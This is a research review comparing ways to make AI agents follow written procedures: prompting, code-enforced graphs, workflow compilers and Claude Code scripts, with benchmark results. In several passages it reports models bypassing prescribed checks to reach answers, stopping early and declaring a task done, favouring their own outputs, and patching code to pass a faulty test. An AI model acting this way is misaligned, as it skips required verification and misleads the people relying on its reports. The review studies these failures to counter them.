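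A run counted as adherent if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct. Raw accuracy also counts correct answers from non-adherent runs. The table covers 12 domains and omits video annotation, because that procedure branched too widely for the threshold to work. Each cell gives the result with the procedure in the prompt, then the result with steps given one at a time.

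| Model | Adherence | Adherent runs on the most common path | Grounded accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | 65.5% → 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 81.7% → 79.2% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 86.9% → 82.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | 87.8% → 84.0% |

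Adherence rose significantly for every model. Grounded accuracy rose significantly only for Ministral. It fell for GLM 5, although weighting all domains equally turns that loss into a small gain. Raw accuracy fell significantly for all three larger models. Ministral gained the most from being given the sequence of steps, apparently because it could carry out most steps but couldn't reliably work out the sequence from a long document.

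The share of trials in which a model reached the correct answer but bypassed the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of this drop follows from the design, because the server withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one. The problem was worst in the business-customer vetting domain, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks.

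Giving the model one step at a time turned few of those shortcuts into grounded successes. With the whole procedure in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 got 73 of the 90 vetting tasks right, 36 of them by a shortcut. With one step at a time, it got 35 right, all of them grounded. A bank that must prove it ran the checks could not use the 36 shortcut answers, so for the bank the change only reduces the number of usable answers from 37 to 35. A user who needs only the right answer loses about half of the 73.

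Results also depended on the structure of the procedure. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, where Ministral and DeepSeek had almost never succeeded while following the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on one of two procedures for detecting referral abuse. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to decision trees in which a model must see later steps to settle an earlier one. A graph whose code picks the branch from a tool's output might avoid this loss, but they left that for later work.

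The adherence result depends on the lenient threshold. If a run must call every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. It isn't clear which threshold is fairer, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. For some branching procedures, Schabert and Peters had to infer the list from successful runs. Step-by-step delivery looks worse if the list comes from runs with the procedure in the prompt, and better if it comes from step-by-step runs. The drop in ungrounded answers holds for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the larger models it depends on the definition.

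Two other features of the study may favour the server. The server sent extra instructions with each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. The team also debugged the procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks it later used for the comparison.

#### Rewriting the text did more than changing who was in control

Before the main comparison, Schabert and Peters ran a "bridge study" of 8,618 trials with DeepSeek V3.2 to compare the original procedures with a version rewritten with the keywords of internet standards ("MUST", "SHOULD", "MAY").

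| What DeepSeek V3.2 received | Raw accuracy | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original text plus information about the tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten text in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten text, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewrite raised raw accuracy by almost 22 points. Releasing the same text step by step then lowered raw accuracy by 4.6 points and hardly changed grounded accuracy. In early experiments, the keywords alone made almost no difference. The version that worked also specified the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and explained how to handle unusual cases.

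Clearer text also raised the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure from 0.3% to 5.1%, perhaps because explicit thresholds let a model infer an answer without calling the tools. Still, a team with a vague procedure has more to gain from rewriting it than from moving control into code, at least with a model like this one. Schabert and Peters didn't test giving the model the original text one step at a time, so it's unknown whether that would compensate for a badly written procedure.

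Releasing steps one by one cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. It raised Ministral's cost from $0.004 to $0.010 per run. Kimi K2.5 with the procedure in its prompt cost $0.021 per run, so a buyer could drop the server, switch from Ministral to Kimi, and gain 18 points of grounded accuracy for about one cent more per run.

### Putting the rules into code as well

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alibaba in which code sets the order of steps and also checks the results. An expert writes the procedure as a program, which calls the model for limited jobs such as choosing a restaurant. The program raises an error if a planned trip doesn't end in the city where it began.

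The program was tested on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which travel itineraries must satisfy the user's stated requirements and some unstated common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With every system using Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56% of the program's itineraries met every constraint, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, Google's team of specialized agents, and 10.40% for a reason-and-act loop.

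The systems differed in more than control flow. Qiu and colleagues also combined several tool calls into single tools, and their program contained the rules that the benchmark scores. To test whether knowing the rules explained the gap, they wrote all 13 into the other agents' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The program scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and the reason-and-act loop 17.0, so enforcing the rules in code apparently helped more than stating them in the prompt.

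These figures may not be reliable, however. The paper defines the score in that test as the average share of constraints satisfied, but by that definition its results on the full benchmark imply about 71 for the program and 62 for the loop, far above 37.2 and 17.0. In the main result, the program's three pass rates (for common sense, stated requirements and both together) are exactly 98, 70 and 64 out of 180, which is the size of the benchmark's validation set, although the paper reports 1,000 test tasks for every method. The program may therefore have been tested on different tasks from the other methods. Code probably does help with rules like these, but the factor of two is uncertain.

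The program satisfied all the stated requirements in 38.9% of itineraries, slightly fewer than ATLAS's 42.0%. Qiu and colleagues say they concentrated on the unstated rules and could add checks for the stated ones. The program's lead over ATLAS also shrank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the program reached 40% and ATLAS 35%.

Their two production systems show more plainly what a check in code can do. One diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. It has to copy a server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server. About six incidents a quarter involved copying memory from a server that was still handling customers' requests. There were none after the team added a check that the server was out of service. The other investigates crashes of an Android app. False alarms among its draft tickets fell from about 30% to 8% once the program was changed to stop whenever it couldn't find the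 relevant source file or a suspect code change.

These are before-and-after figures from a company's own operations, without a control group. Even taken at face value, they support a narrower claim than the one about control flow, because a developer could put the memory check inside the copying tool, as with the approval rule in the refund tool, and still let a model choose every step.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the benefit was smaller on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, where their program solved 17 of 30 tasks and a reason-and-act loop solved 13. Both failed on tasks such as growing plants, which require discoveries that a fixed procedure can't anticipate.

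#### A desktop benchmark and a closer comparison

Qi and colleagues support their argument with results from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. Their agent, which runs its main loop in code and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time reached 80.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without their program reached 72.1%. Their agent had a limit of 15 steps, while the other two had a limit of 100.

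The comparison covers only the three areas of OSWorld that the agent targets: the Chrome browser, the operating system, and tasks that span several applications. Qi and colleagues took the competing scores from the leaderboard instead of running those systems themselves. A "step" may also involve different amounts of work in different systems. When the model is the same, the agent leads by 14.7 points, but the prompts, tools and screen handling may also differ.

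*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which LangChain raised the success rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the program around the model. That gain of 13.7 points is almost as large as the lead on OSWorld.

Fixed workflows had a smaller advantage in a comparison that used the same tools and model on both sides. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested workflows written for 19 tasks against a reason-and-act loop, using DeepSeek-V3.1 for both. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the loop scored 0.56 and cost $1.66.

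The workflows scored higher on 12 tasks and the loop on seven. The largest gaps were on calculations from financial data (0.75 against 0.32) and on tax questions (0.50 against 0.15). The gap was much smaller on other calculations with many rules, such as those involving airline rules (0.98 against 0.89). The loop did better on some short puzzles about dates and tables, and slightly better on τ-bench's retail conversations (0.56 against 0.52).

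Unequal effort may explain part of the workflows' average lead over the loop. The team spent about six weeks on the project and tuned the workflows by hand, but gave the loop a default prompt. In a side experiment, tuning the prompt for a single model call without tools raised its average from 0.47 to 0.56, a gain about as large as the workflows' lead.

### Where the procedure in the prompt wins

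The strongest evidence against imposed workflows comes from *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote flowcharts for travel booking (14 nodes), Zoom technical support (14 nodes) and insurance claims (55 nodes). In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the entire flowchart in its prompt. In the other, LangGraph ran the same model through the flowchart one node at a time, showing it only the current node's instructions. Another copy of Claude played the customer in 200 conversations per condition and domain.

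| Conversations that failed | Flowchart in the prompt | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

A conversation failed if a model judge gave it three or fewer points out of five for following the procedure to an end. The judge was also Claude, which might give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the flowchart in the prompt scored significantly better in 11 of 15 comparisons and LangGraph in none, but the difference in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared.

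With LangGraph, the agent ended conversations too early, looped or skipped phases. Qi and colleagues expect these errors when a model directs the run. They occurred here because LangGraph still called the model to choose an edge wherever the flowchart branched. The graph also kept the model from seeing the whole procedure when it made these choices.

The study therefore provides little evidence about graphs in which code picks the edge, as when the refund graph compares $240 with $200. The conversations also involved no tools or databases, so they could not include the failure that matters most for refunds, in which an agent pays before it checks. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may still help with tools, with weaker models, and when different steps need different models.

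Read this way, the study fits quite well with Schabert and Peters's. In both, capable models got worse overall results when they could see only one step. Schabert and Peters also checked which tools the agents called. The fixed steps did better on this measure, an advantage that a judge of conversations would miss.

The studies report different cost results because their designs send different text to the model. Schabert and Peters sent the growing conversation again with every step and didn't use caching, which would have made repeated text cheaper. Dennis and colleagues included the full flowchart in every call, so the version without a graph cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the LangGraph version, even though LangGraph needed up to 1.7 times as many calls. In Kumar and colleagues' workflows, each call received only the context it needed. A graph saves money if it keeps the context of each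 call small, but otherwise it may well increase the cost.

### Coding agents treat a plan as advice

Software repair was an early success for fixed workflows. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless, which ran three fixed stages (locating a bug, repairing it and validating the repair) and outperformed agents that planned their own steps. Coding agents such as SWE-agent and OpenHands now put a similar plan in the prompt, but the model can deviate from it.

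Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely models do follow it. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Their compliance score is a geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

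Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur in the run. Order is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases across the plan and the run combined, so extra phases lower it. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, which gives a compliance of 0.63.

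Compliance with the plan varied between models. Devstral-small nearly always went through the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and wrote one for harder bugs. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, including the two DeepSeek models, which had followed it less closely. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate.

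A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan, but some of the harm had little to do with planning. With the reproduction phase removed, the program ended 349 DeepSeek-R1 runs because the model kept producing malformed tool calls.

Some departures from the plan helped. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Without a plan, each model solved 11 to 34 problems that it failed to solve with one, and 4 to 16 of these remained after allowing for random variation. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code to pass that test.

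A graph that enforced the plan would have prevented both the harmful omissions and these useful departures from it, so the quality of a plan matters more when code enforces it. The four models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may need the plan less or follow it better.

### What organizations deploy, and a middle course

Deployed agents commonly followed a fixed structure in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed systems studied in detail used structured workflows. One always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but the agent chooses how to complete each part. In the paper's survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The teams said they valued control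 and human oversight. These findings show what the teams trusted at the time, but they aren't evidence that the workflows performed better than free agents would have.

A model can also choose the route through a graph that limits its options. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for quantum chemistry. After each node, a small model picks the next one from the successors that the graph permits and supplies its inputs, which the runtime checks before starting the node. In one run, after the system had optimized the shape of a molecule, the small model chose a frequency calculation because the user had asked for energies that depend on it.

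Limiting the options didn't make the results repeatable. With GPT-5 as the main model, an exercise had a 99% chance of fully succeeding in at least one of three runs, but only a 54% chance of fully succeeding in all three. Full success required a perfect numerical score and more than 90% from a model judge, so many failures may have been small.

The evidence favours different arrangements for different tasks, and often a mixture of them.

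| Condition | Arrangement it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The written procedure is vague | Rewrite it before choosing | The rewrite added 22 points in Schabert and Peters' study of one model |
| The steps are known and the model is small | Program-directed | Ministral gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy |
| The steps are known, the model is strong, and only the result matters | Procedure in the prompt | Raw accuracy of the three larger models fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points with fixed steps; Dennis and colleagues found fewer failures without a graph |
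| Someone must be able to show that the checks ran | Program-directed | Ungrounded answers almost disappeared, though partly by design and under a lenient threshold |
| One action must never happen before a check | A check in code, under either arrangement | Unsafe memory copies fell from about six a quarter to none in Qiu and colleagues' system |
| The same steps apply to many items | A loop in code | The argument of Qi and colleagues, which needs no experiment for simple loops |
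| The task is a calculation from financial data or tax rules | Program-directed | 0.75 against 0.32 on financial data and 0.50 against 0.15 on tax in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, though other calculations showed small gaps |
| The next step depends on the whole conversation | A model that can see the whole procedure, with code limiting its options where needed | Dennis and colleagues; the design of Bai and colleagues |
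| Nobody can list the steps in advance | Model-directed, with limits in code | Mostly argument; Qiu and colleagues' program failed on tasks that needed discovery, but so did the free agent |

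## Turning a written procedure into a graph

A runtime can enforce only the steps and conditions in its graph, but most organizations keep their procedures as prose. *Synapse* (2026), which presents a method for repairing agents' written instructions, explains why prose is hard to convert into a graph. Prose has no syntax to mark which words name an operation, a condition or a value. A condition in one sentence may govern an action in another, and two phrases may refer to the same value.

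Prose also leaves out details. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expense procedure that covers items under $250 and excludes items over $250, but doesn't address items that cost exactly $250. The procedure also requires employees to get approval from the purchasing manager, but doesn't explain how a program would identify the manager.

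### Converting a procedure by hand

Suppose the kitchen shop's refund policy reads: "Check the order before you refund anything. We refund goods that arrive damaged if the customer tells us within 30 days. Refunds over $200 need a supervisor. Always tell the customer the outcome."

Turning a written procedure into a graph starts with listing its steps, each with one goal. The policy explicitly includes the lookup, the refund, the approval and the reply. It also implies three other steps: reading the request, judging it and comparing the price with $200.

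Next, write down what each step reads and writes.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Customer's message | Order number, complaint |
| Look up the order | Order number | Item, price, delivery date |
| Judge against policy | Complaint, delivery date | Eligible or not, rule applied |
| Check the amount | Price | Approval needed or not |
| Ask a person | Complaint, item, price, rule applied | Approved or not, approver |
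| Issue the refund | Order number, price | Refund number |
| Write to the customer | Eligible or not, approved or not, refund number | Reply |

The last row shows a problem with ineligible requests, which go straight from the policy judgement to the reply and so have no refund number. Either the reply step must handle a missing number, or the shop needs a separate refusal letter.

The next step is to make every branch condition exact. "Within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order, the dispatch or the delivery, and may or may not include day 30. In Nakayama and colleagues' system, a model checks five things for such gaps: what starts the procedure, which inputs it needs, whether the order of steps and every branch are unambiguous, what the result should look like, and what happens after an error. The model turns each gap into a question for a person, because only someone who knows the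 business can answer it.

It also helps to record how to verify each condition. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu and colleagues describe a compiler that pairs banking rules, such as "the username must exist", with the tool calls that check them. The model has to cite an excerpt of the tool's output as evidence.

The next task is to split any step that gives the model too much to do. In the shop's policy step, the model has to judge the damage and count the days since delivery. Code can count the days, so the model only has to judge the cracked hopper.

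The last step is to test the graph against the text with cases near the boundaries, such as a complaint on day 30 or a refund of exactly $200. This means working out each result from the text and then separately from the graph. If the two results differ, either the graph is wrong or the text is ambiguous.

### A referral that goes to the wrong program

In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) automate most of this work with a compiler called ARTIC. Their main example is an agent that assigns patients to either complex care or a chronic disease program. A patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or recent acute use of medical services.

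One patient's doctor has asked for chronic care, and the medical record lists chronic conditions. But the notes also describe a recent flare-up of heart failure, so the patient belongs in complex care. An agent with the whole procedure in its prompt may wrongly rely on the doctor's request instead of the notes about the flare-up. It may also misread an "or" in the procedure as "and", and reject a patient who has had a recent flare-up because they don't also have a high risk score.

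Splitting the procedure among several subagents doesn't necessarily help. If each one sends everything it found to the next, the subagent that makes the decision still has to pick the right evidence from a crowded context and apply the same compound condition.

ARTIC instead divides the workflow around artifacts, which are named intermediate results such as "risk score" or "recent utilization". Each step declares which artifacts it reads and writes, and it receives only the ones it reads. In the referral workflow, one step computes the risk score, a second checks eligibility for complex care, and a third checks eligibility for chronic care, which makes the "or" part of the workflow's structure. The second step receives the risk score and the utilization notes but not the doctor's message, so it can't give that message too much weight.

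### Measuring how much a step carries

ARTIC determines what to split by first estimating the smallest steps implicit in a prompt, each with one goal and one artifact, and then computing four measures.

Cyclomatic complexity, a software metric, measures branching. For simple two-way branches, it equals the number of branches plus one. The refund graph has three such branches, so a single prompt containing the whole refund procedure would score 4.

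Context pressure, C, estimates how much text one agent must handle:

- For two steps in sequence, C is the sum of their loads.
- For a branch, C is the largest of three loads: the condition and each of the two routes.
- For a loop, C is the load of one pass times the expected number of passes.

If reading a medical record takes 3,000 tokens and the two routes after it take 2,000 and 500, the pressure is 5,000 tokens, provided the condition that chooses between the routes is short. Reading ten such records in a loop would take 30,000 tokens.

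Compaction pressure matters for long runs, in which an agent replaces older context with a summary. ARTIC measures it by adding up, at each point in the run, the sizes of all artifacts that later steps still need, and taking the highest total. The higher this total, the more the summary has to preserve.

The fourth measure, artifact cost, is the total size of all saved artifacts. It discourages needless splitting, because every split creates another result to store and pass on. A language model drafts the workflow, a program reports where the measures are high, and the model revises the draft.

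### Three validation passes

A revised workflow may be easy to run and still misstate the procedure, so ARTIC validates it in three ways.

The static pass uses ordinary code to check the syntax and confirm that every artifact a step reads is available on every route to that step. In Xu and colleagues' example, a procedure retrieves the medical record only for high-risk patients but then cross-checks utilization for everyone. If the cross-check needs the record, the procedure reaches that step without it for low-risk patients, which is the same fault as the shop's missing refund number.

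The inductive pass breaks the check that a workflow matches the text into smaller checks. When the compiler has replaced one written instruction with two steps joined by an artifact, a model checks whether the artifact is a sensible intermediate point in the instruction, whether the first step matches the part of the instruction before that point, and whether the second step matches the rest. If all three hold, the pair matches the instruction. Similar rules cover branches and loops.

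The third pass, dry-run simulation, supplies concrete cases for these checks. ARTIC lists the yes-or-no conditions in a passage and generates cases in which changing one condition changes the result. For the referral, the useful cases are a patient with a high risk score but no acute episode, and one with an acute episode but no high score, because "or" and "and" give different answers only for these patients. Models then simulate the source text and the compiled workflow separately, and ARTIC compares the results.

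In one draft, a step checked whether a referral message existed but not whether its sender qualified. The two simulations handled a referral from a non-qualifying sender differently, which exposed the omission.

Xu and colleagues also sketch a proof that if the small checks pass, the whole workflow matches the source text. But the proof defines the meaning of the source text by how a model simulates it. If the model misreads a sentence in the same way in both simulations, they agree and the error goes undetected.

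### What ARTIC achieved

The evaluation used 488 cases from 11 workflows. Ten of the workflows are business procedures that Xu and colleagues attribute to SOP-Bench, and the eleventh is a medical procedure from χ-Bench, a healthcare simulator. Three models ran every workflow in four forms.

| Average success | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text in the prompt | 62% | 46% | 60% |
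| Text rewritten by a model | 66% | 46% | 76% |
| Python code written by a coding agent | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| ARTIC workflow | 85% | 82% | 85% |

The scores measure whether final outputs are correct, not whether the agent followed the procedure. Chat2Workflow, an earlier converter designed for more human guidance, averaged 32% in the same test with GLM-4.7-Flash.

On the medical workflow, plain code scored 8% to 12%, text scored 36% to 48%, and ARTIC scored 76% to 88%. Xu and colleagues inspected generated code that had done well on simpler procedures and found that it often relied on fixed rules such as keyword matching. Such rules may be enough to classify a simple account, but they are poorly suited to interpreting a patient's notes. The results from the ten business workflows fit this explanation, because the code scored exactly the same with all three models, as one would expect if the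 model had little influence on the result. ARTIC's scores were also identical across models in five of the ten, so part of its success may come from work that it moved into code.

Two workflows pull down GPT-OSS-120B's average for text. The model scored 0% on order fulfilment and 9% on patient intake. Without them, ARTIC's lead over text shrinks from 36 points to about 25, similar to its lead with the other two models. Xu and colleagues don't explain the two scores. Difficulty is an unlikely cause, since both procedures are among the three shortest and have hardly any branches. Nandi and colleagues, whose models included GPT-OSS-120B, found an average success rate of 88.1% on patient intake. Rewriting the text barely changed the scores (0% and 12%), but the same model scored 90% and 97% with ARTIC's version. A problem with tool calls or output format in the text setup would fit this pattern,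 but confirming it would require the traces.

#### Failures that return to the same cases

Xu and colleagues ran each medical case ten times with one model. About 72% of cases succeeded in all ten runs (pass^10) with the compiled workflow, compared with 16% with the text. The reported declines of 16 and 35 points between one run and ten imply single-run success rates of about 88% and 51%.

If every run had failed independently with the same probability, pass^10 would have been about 28% for the compiled workflow (0.88¹⁰) and 0.1% for the text (0.51¹⁰). Both observed figures are far higher, so the failures are concentrated in particular cases. The observed figures imply that 18 of the domain's 25 cases never failed with the compiled workflow, while the other seven succeeded in slightly more than half of their runs. With the text, only four cases never failed.

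The compiled workflow was also less sensitive to the choice of model. Across six models, its success rate on the medical cases ranged from 72% to 88%, compared with 28% to 60% for the text version. The six models either all passed or all failed on 80% of cases with the compiled workflow, and on 48% with the text version. Xu and colleagues also retested cases that both versions had solved, this time making model requests fail or forcing the agent to summarize its context early. The compiled workflow still solved all of them, while the text version solved 80% in the hardest condition.

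Compiling a business procedure with GLM-5 typically took less than five minutes and cost under $3 on average. A more expensive compiler model didn't clearly help. On the medical workflow, GLM-5's version cost $2.02 to compile and scored 80%, Sonnet 4.6's cost $13.27 and scored 84%, and GPT-5.4's cost $38.19 and scored 76%. Each case is worth four points, so these differences of one or two cases mean little. None of the three matched the 88% in the main results, which suggests that compiling the same text again can change the outcome of a few cases.

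### Clearer instructions or enforcement?

A compiled workflow differs from the original text in wording, step size, context and control flow, and any of these could explain its higher score. Wording alone can matter a lot, as Schabert and Peters found with their rewritten procedures. In ARTIC's evaluation, the rewritten text achieved about two-thirds of the total gain for Qwen3-235B, less than a fifth for GLM-4.7-Flash and none for GPT-OSS-120B. This comparison is rough because a different tool did the rewriting, and its text may have been less precise than ARTIC's.

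Removing parts of ARTIC is more informative. Xu and colleagues tested several versions on the medical workflow with GLM-4.7-Flash:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original text | 48% |
| Compiled, with neither splitting nor validation | 0% |
| Compiled and validated, but without splitting | 48% |
| Compiled and split, but without validation | 72% |
| Compiled, split and validated, without dry runs | 80% |
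| Full ARTIC | 88% |

"Splitting" here means the whole process of revising steps that score high on the four measures. Without splitting, a validated workflow did no better than the written procedure, so enforcing the order of the steps added no measurable benefit in this domain. Most of the gain came from smaller steps with less to read. Deploying a model's first draft of a converted procedure may therefore bring no improvement.

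Yu and colleagues separated the effect of instructions from that of runtime support more cleanly on SOPBench's banking tasks. One group of runs had the official text in the prompt, and another had the full compiled program there as text. In the third, a runtime tracked the model's place in the program and showed the model only the current part.

| Model | Official text | Compiled text | Compiled text with runtime guidance |
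|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 16 of the 22.4 points came from the compiled text. Nearly all of the improvement was in correct refusals, which rose from 68.6% to 93% and then to 100%. A prose version with the same content scored 88%, so the text didn't have to look like code. Adding only the verification methods to the official text raised the score to 76.8%, so organizing the rules around each customer request seems to have mattered more than the extra information.

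When Yu and colleagues pooled results from seven domains, guidance from the runtime helped the two strongest models, had no significant effect on two in between, and badly hurt the two weakest. GPT-4o mini, for example, often kept checking conditions after it had finished the task.

The runtime recorded deviations from this guidance but did not prevent them, so the model could still take any action at any time. Yu and colleagues recommend putting hard checks for irreversible actions in the tools themselves. Their compiler had an easier task than ARTIC because it started from machine-readable rules rather than prose.

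### Removing the model from the run

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the model mainly to write the program. A person describes the workflow in YAML, a structured text format. The model then fills in a function of 20 to 50 lines inside a tested template, which must pass four checks: security, syntax, a trial run, and comparison with known answers. After that, code handles all control flow.

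Whether such a program can run without a model depends on the task. On 400 requests that required choosing a function and its parameters, the compiled programs made no model calls at run time and got 96% right. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 per request, so compiling uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. However, the 96% comes from 400 separate compilations, apparently one for each request, so it measures how often compilation succeeds rather than how well a finished program would handle new requests with different wording.

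On 5,680 invoices with poor scans and varied layouts, programs without a model extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly. A version that called the model for each extraction reached 80%, the same as asking the model directly, and read individual invoice items more accurately (80.4% against 74.5%). *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), which builds workflows from records of successful runs instead of written procedures, similarly found that one family of tasks needed no model decisions, while the others kept a few in each run.

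In Trooskens and colleagues' example of an insurance decision, a model reads a patient's chart and fills in four fields, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes and whether earlier treatment failed. Code then sends the case to a person if a blood value is implausible. Otherwise it approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and a failed earlier treatment. Because this rule is written in code, its "or" cannot be misread at run time. But, as in the refund graph, if the model makes a wrong judgement, such as recording diabetes in a patient who doesn't have it, the code acts on that mistake.

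Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, objects that this kind of compilation gives up all adaptability at run time. The compiled program cannot change its route, as with any fixed graph, but it can still call a model for a limited job.

### What compilation cannot fix

Some procedures depend on judgement that no one has written down. When a company's name doesn't match its website, address or email, staff following SOP-Bench's business-verification procedure must use their experience to decide whether a colleague made a typing error or the company made up the details. ARTIC can give the model the relevant facts in one focused step, but the model still has to decide. The success rate rose from 44–48% with the text of the procedure to 62–64% with ARTIC, the second-lowest result among ARTIC's 11 workflows.

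ARTIC scored lowest on warehouse inspection, at 50% with every model. Xu and colleagues group this task with business verification as one that depends on the model's judgement. Yet Qwen3-235B scored 80% with the original text, so it could evidently make most of the judgements, and compiling the procedure lowered its score by 30 points. The generated code also scored 50% with every model. Perhaps both programs applied a literal reading of the procedure that a capable model would have corrected. ARTIC's validation didn't prevent the loss, so it's worth running the original text and the compiled workflow on the same real cases before replacing the text with the workflow.

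Conversion also has to be repeated when the procedure changes. If a company raises its expense limit from $250 to $300 and generates the workflow again, it can lose every correction a developer made to the old version. Nakayama and colleagues therefore put clarified business rules back into the written procedure and keep technical details, such as which system to query, in a separate file. On eight workflows, the share of regenerated instructions that worked like the developer's corrected version rose from 12% to 58%. Some of that rise may come from the scoring, which allows for differences that the separate file explains. When they revised the procedures in three ways, the saved knowledge covered 79.5% of the new gaps, and a person would still have had to fill the rest.

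## Letting the model write and reuse its own workflows

Many jobs have no written procedure to convert into a graph. Since May 2026, Claude Code has offered what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows for such jobs. The model writes these workflows as JavaScript scripts, like the one for the 300 faulty grinders. If somebody saves a script and runs it again, it becomes a static template, even though it is still called a dynamic workflow.

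### A script that audits 50 files

Suppose the kitchen shop wants to know whether any of the 50 files in its payment software can issue a refund without checking the amount. In simplified form, the model's script might look like this:

```
files = args                           // 50 file paths

reports = pipeline(files, file =>
    agent("List every place in " + file + " that issues
           a refund without checking the amount",
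           schema: FINDINGS))

findings = all findings in reports that are not null
missed   = files whose report is null

verdicts = parallel(for each finding:
    agent("Try to refute this: " + finding, schema: VERDICT))

return { confirmed:  findings whose verdict is "stands",
         unverified: findings whose verdict is null,
         missed }
```

In Anthropic's documentation, `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` starts a set of them at once and waits for them all. A schema makes a subagent return structured data, which the runtime checks, and the call fails after five invalid attempts. Results stay in script variables such as `reports`, so the conversation that requested the audit receives three short lists instead of 50 reports.

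If a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, its result is null. Anthropic's sample script drops null entries. The shop's script also returns the missed files, because otherwise an audit of 47 files would look the same as an audit of 50. It keeps unverified findings separate for a similar reason, as Anthropic's built-in research workflow does with claims that its checkers couldn't examine.

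### The three failures this is meant to counter

According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), three failures become more likely the longer Claude works on a complex task in a single context. It may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own results when asked to judge them. And it can gradually lose track of the goal, especially when the program replaces older context with a summary that omits a constraint such as "don't do X".

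The script addresses early stopping most directly, because its loop starts a subagent for file 36 even if the model would have stopped at 35. That subagent may still skim a long file and report nothing. The script also sends each finding to a checker with a fresh context, to counter the model's preference for its own work. But a checker that runs on the same model may misread the code in the same way.

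Giving each subagent a short, focused instruction makes it less likely to lose the goal, but the subagent has only the information the script passes to it. If the model writes a script for 50 subagents and leaves out the user's request to ignore test files, none of them will receive it.

Anthropic publishes no measurements of these benefits, such as rates of the three failures with and without a workflow. The claim about loops needs little evidence. The other two are plausible, but they are reports from the people who built the tool.

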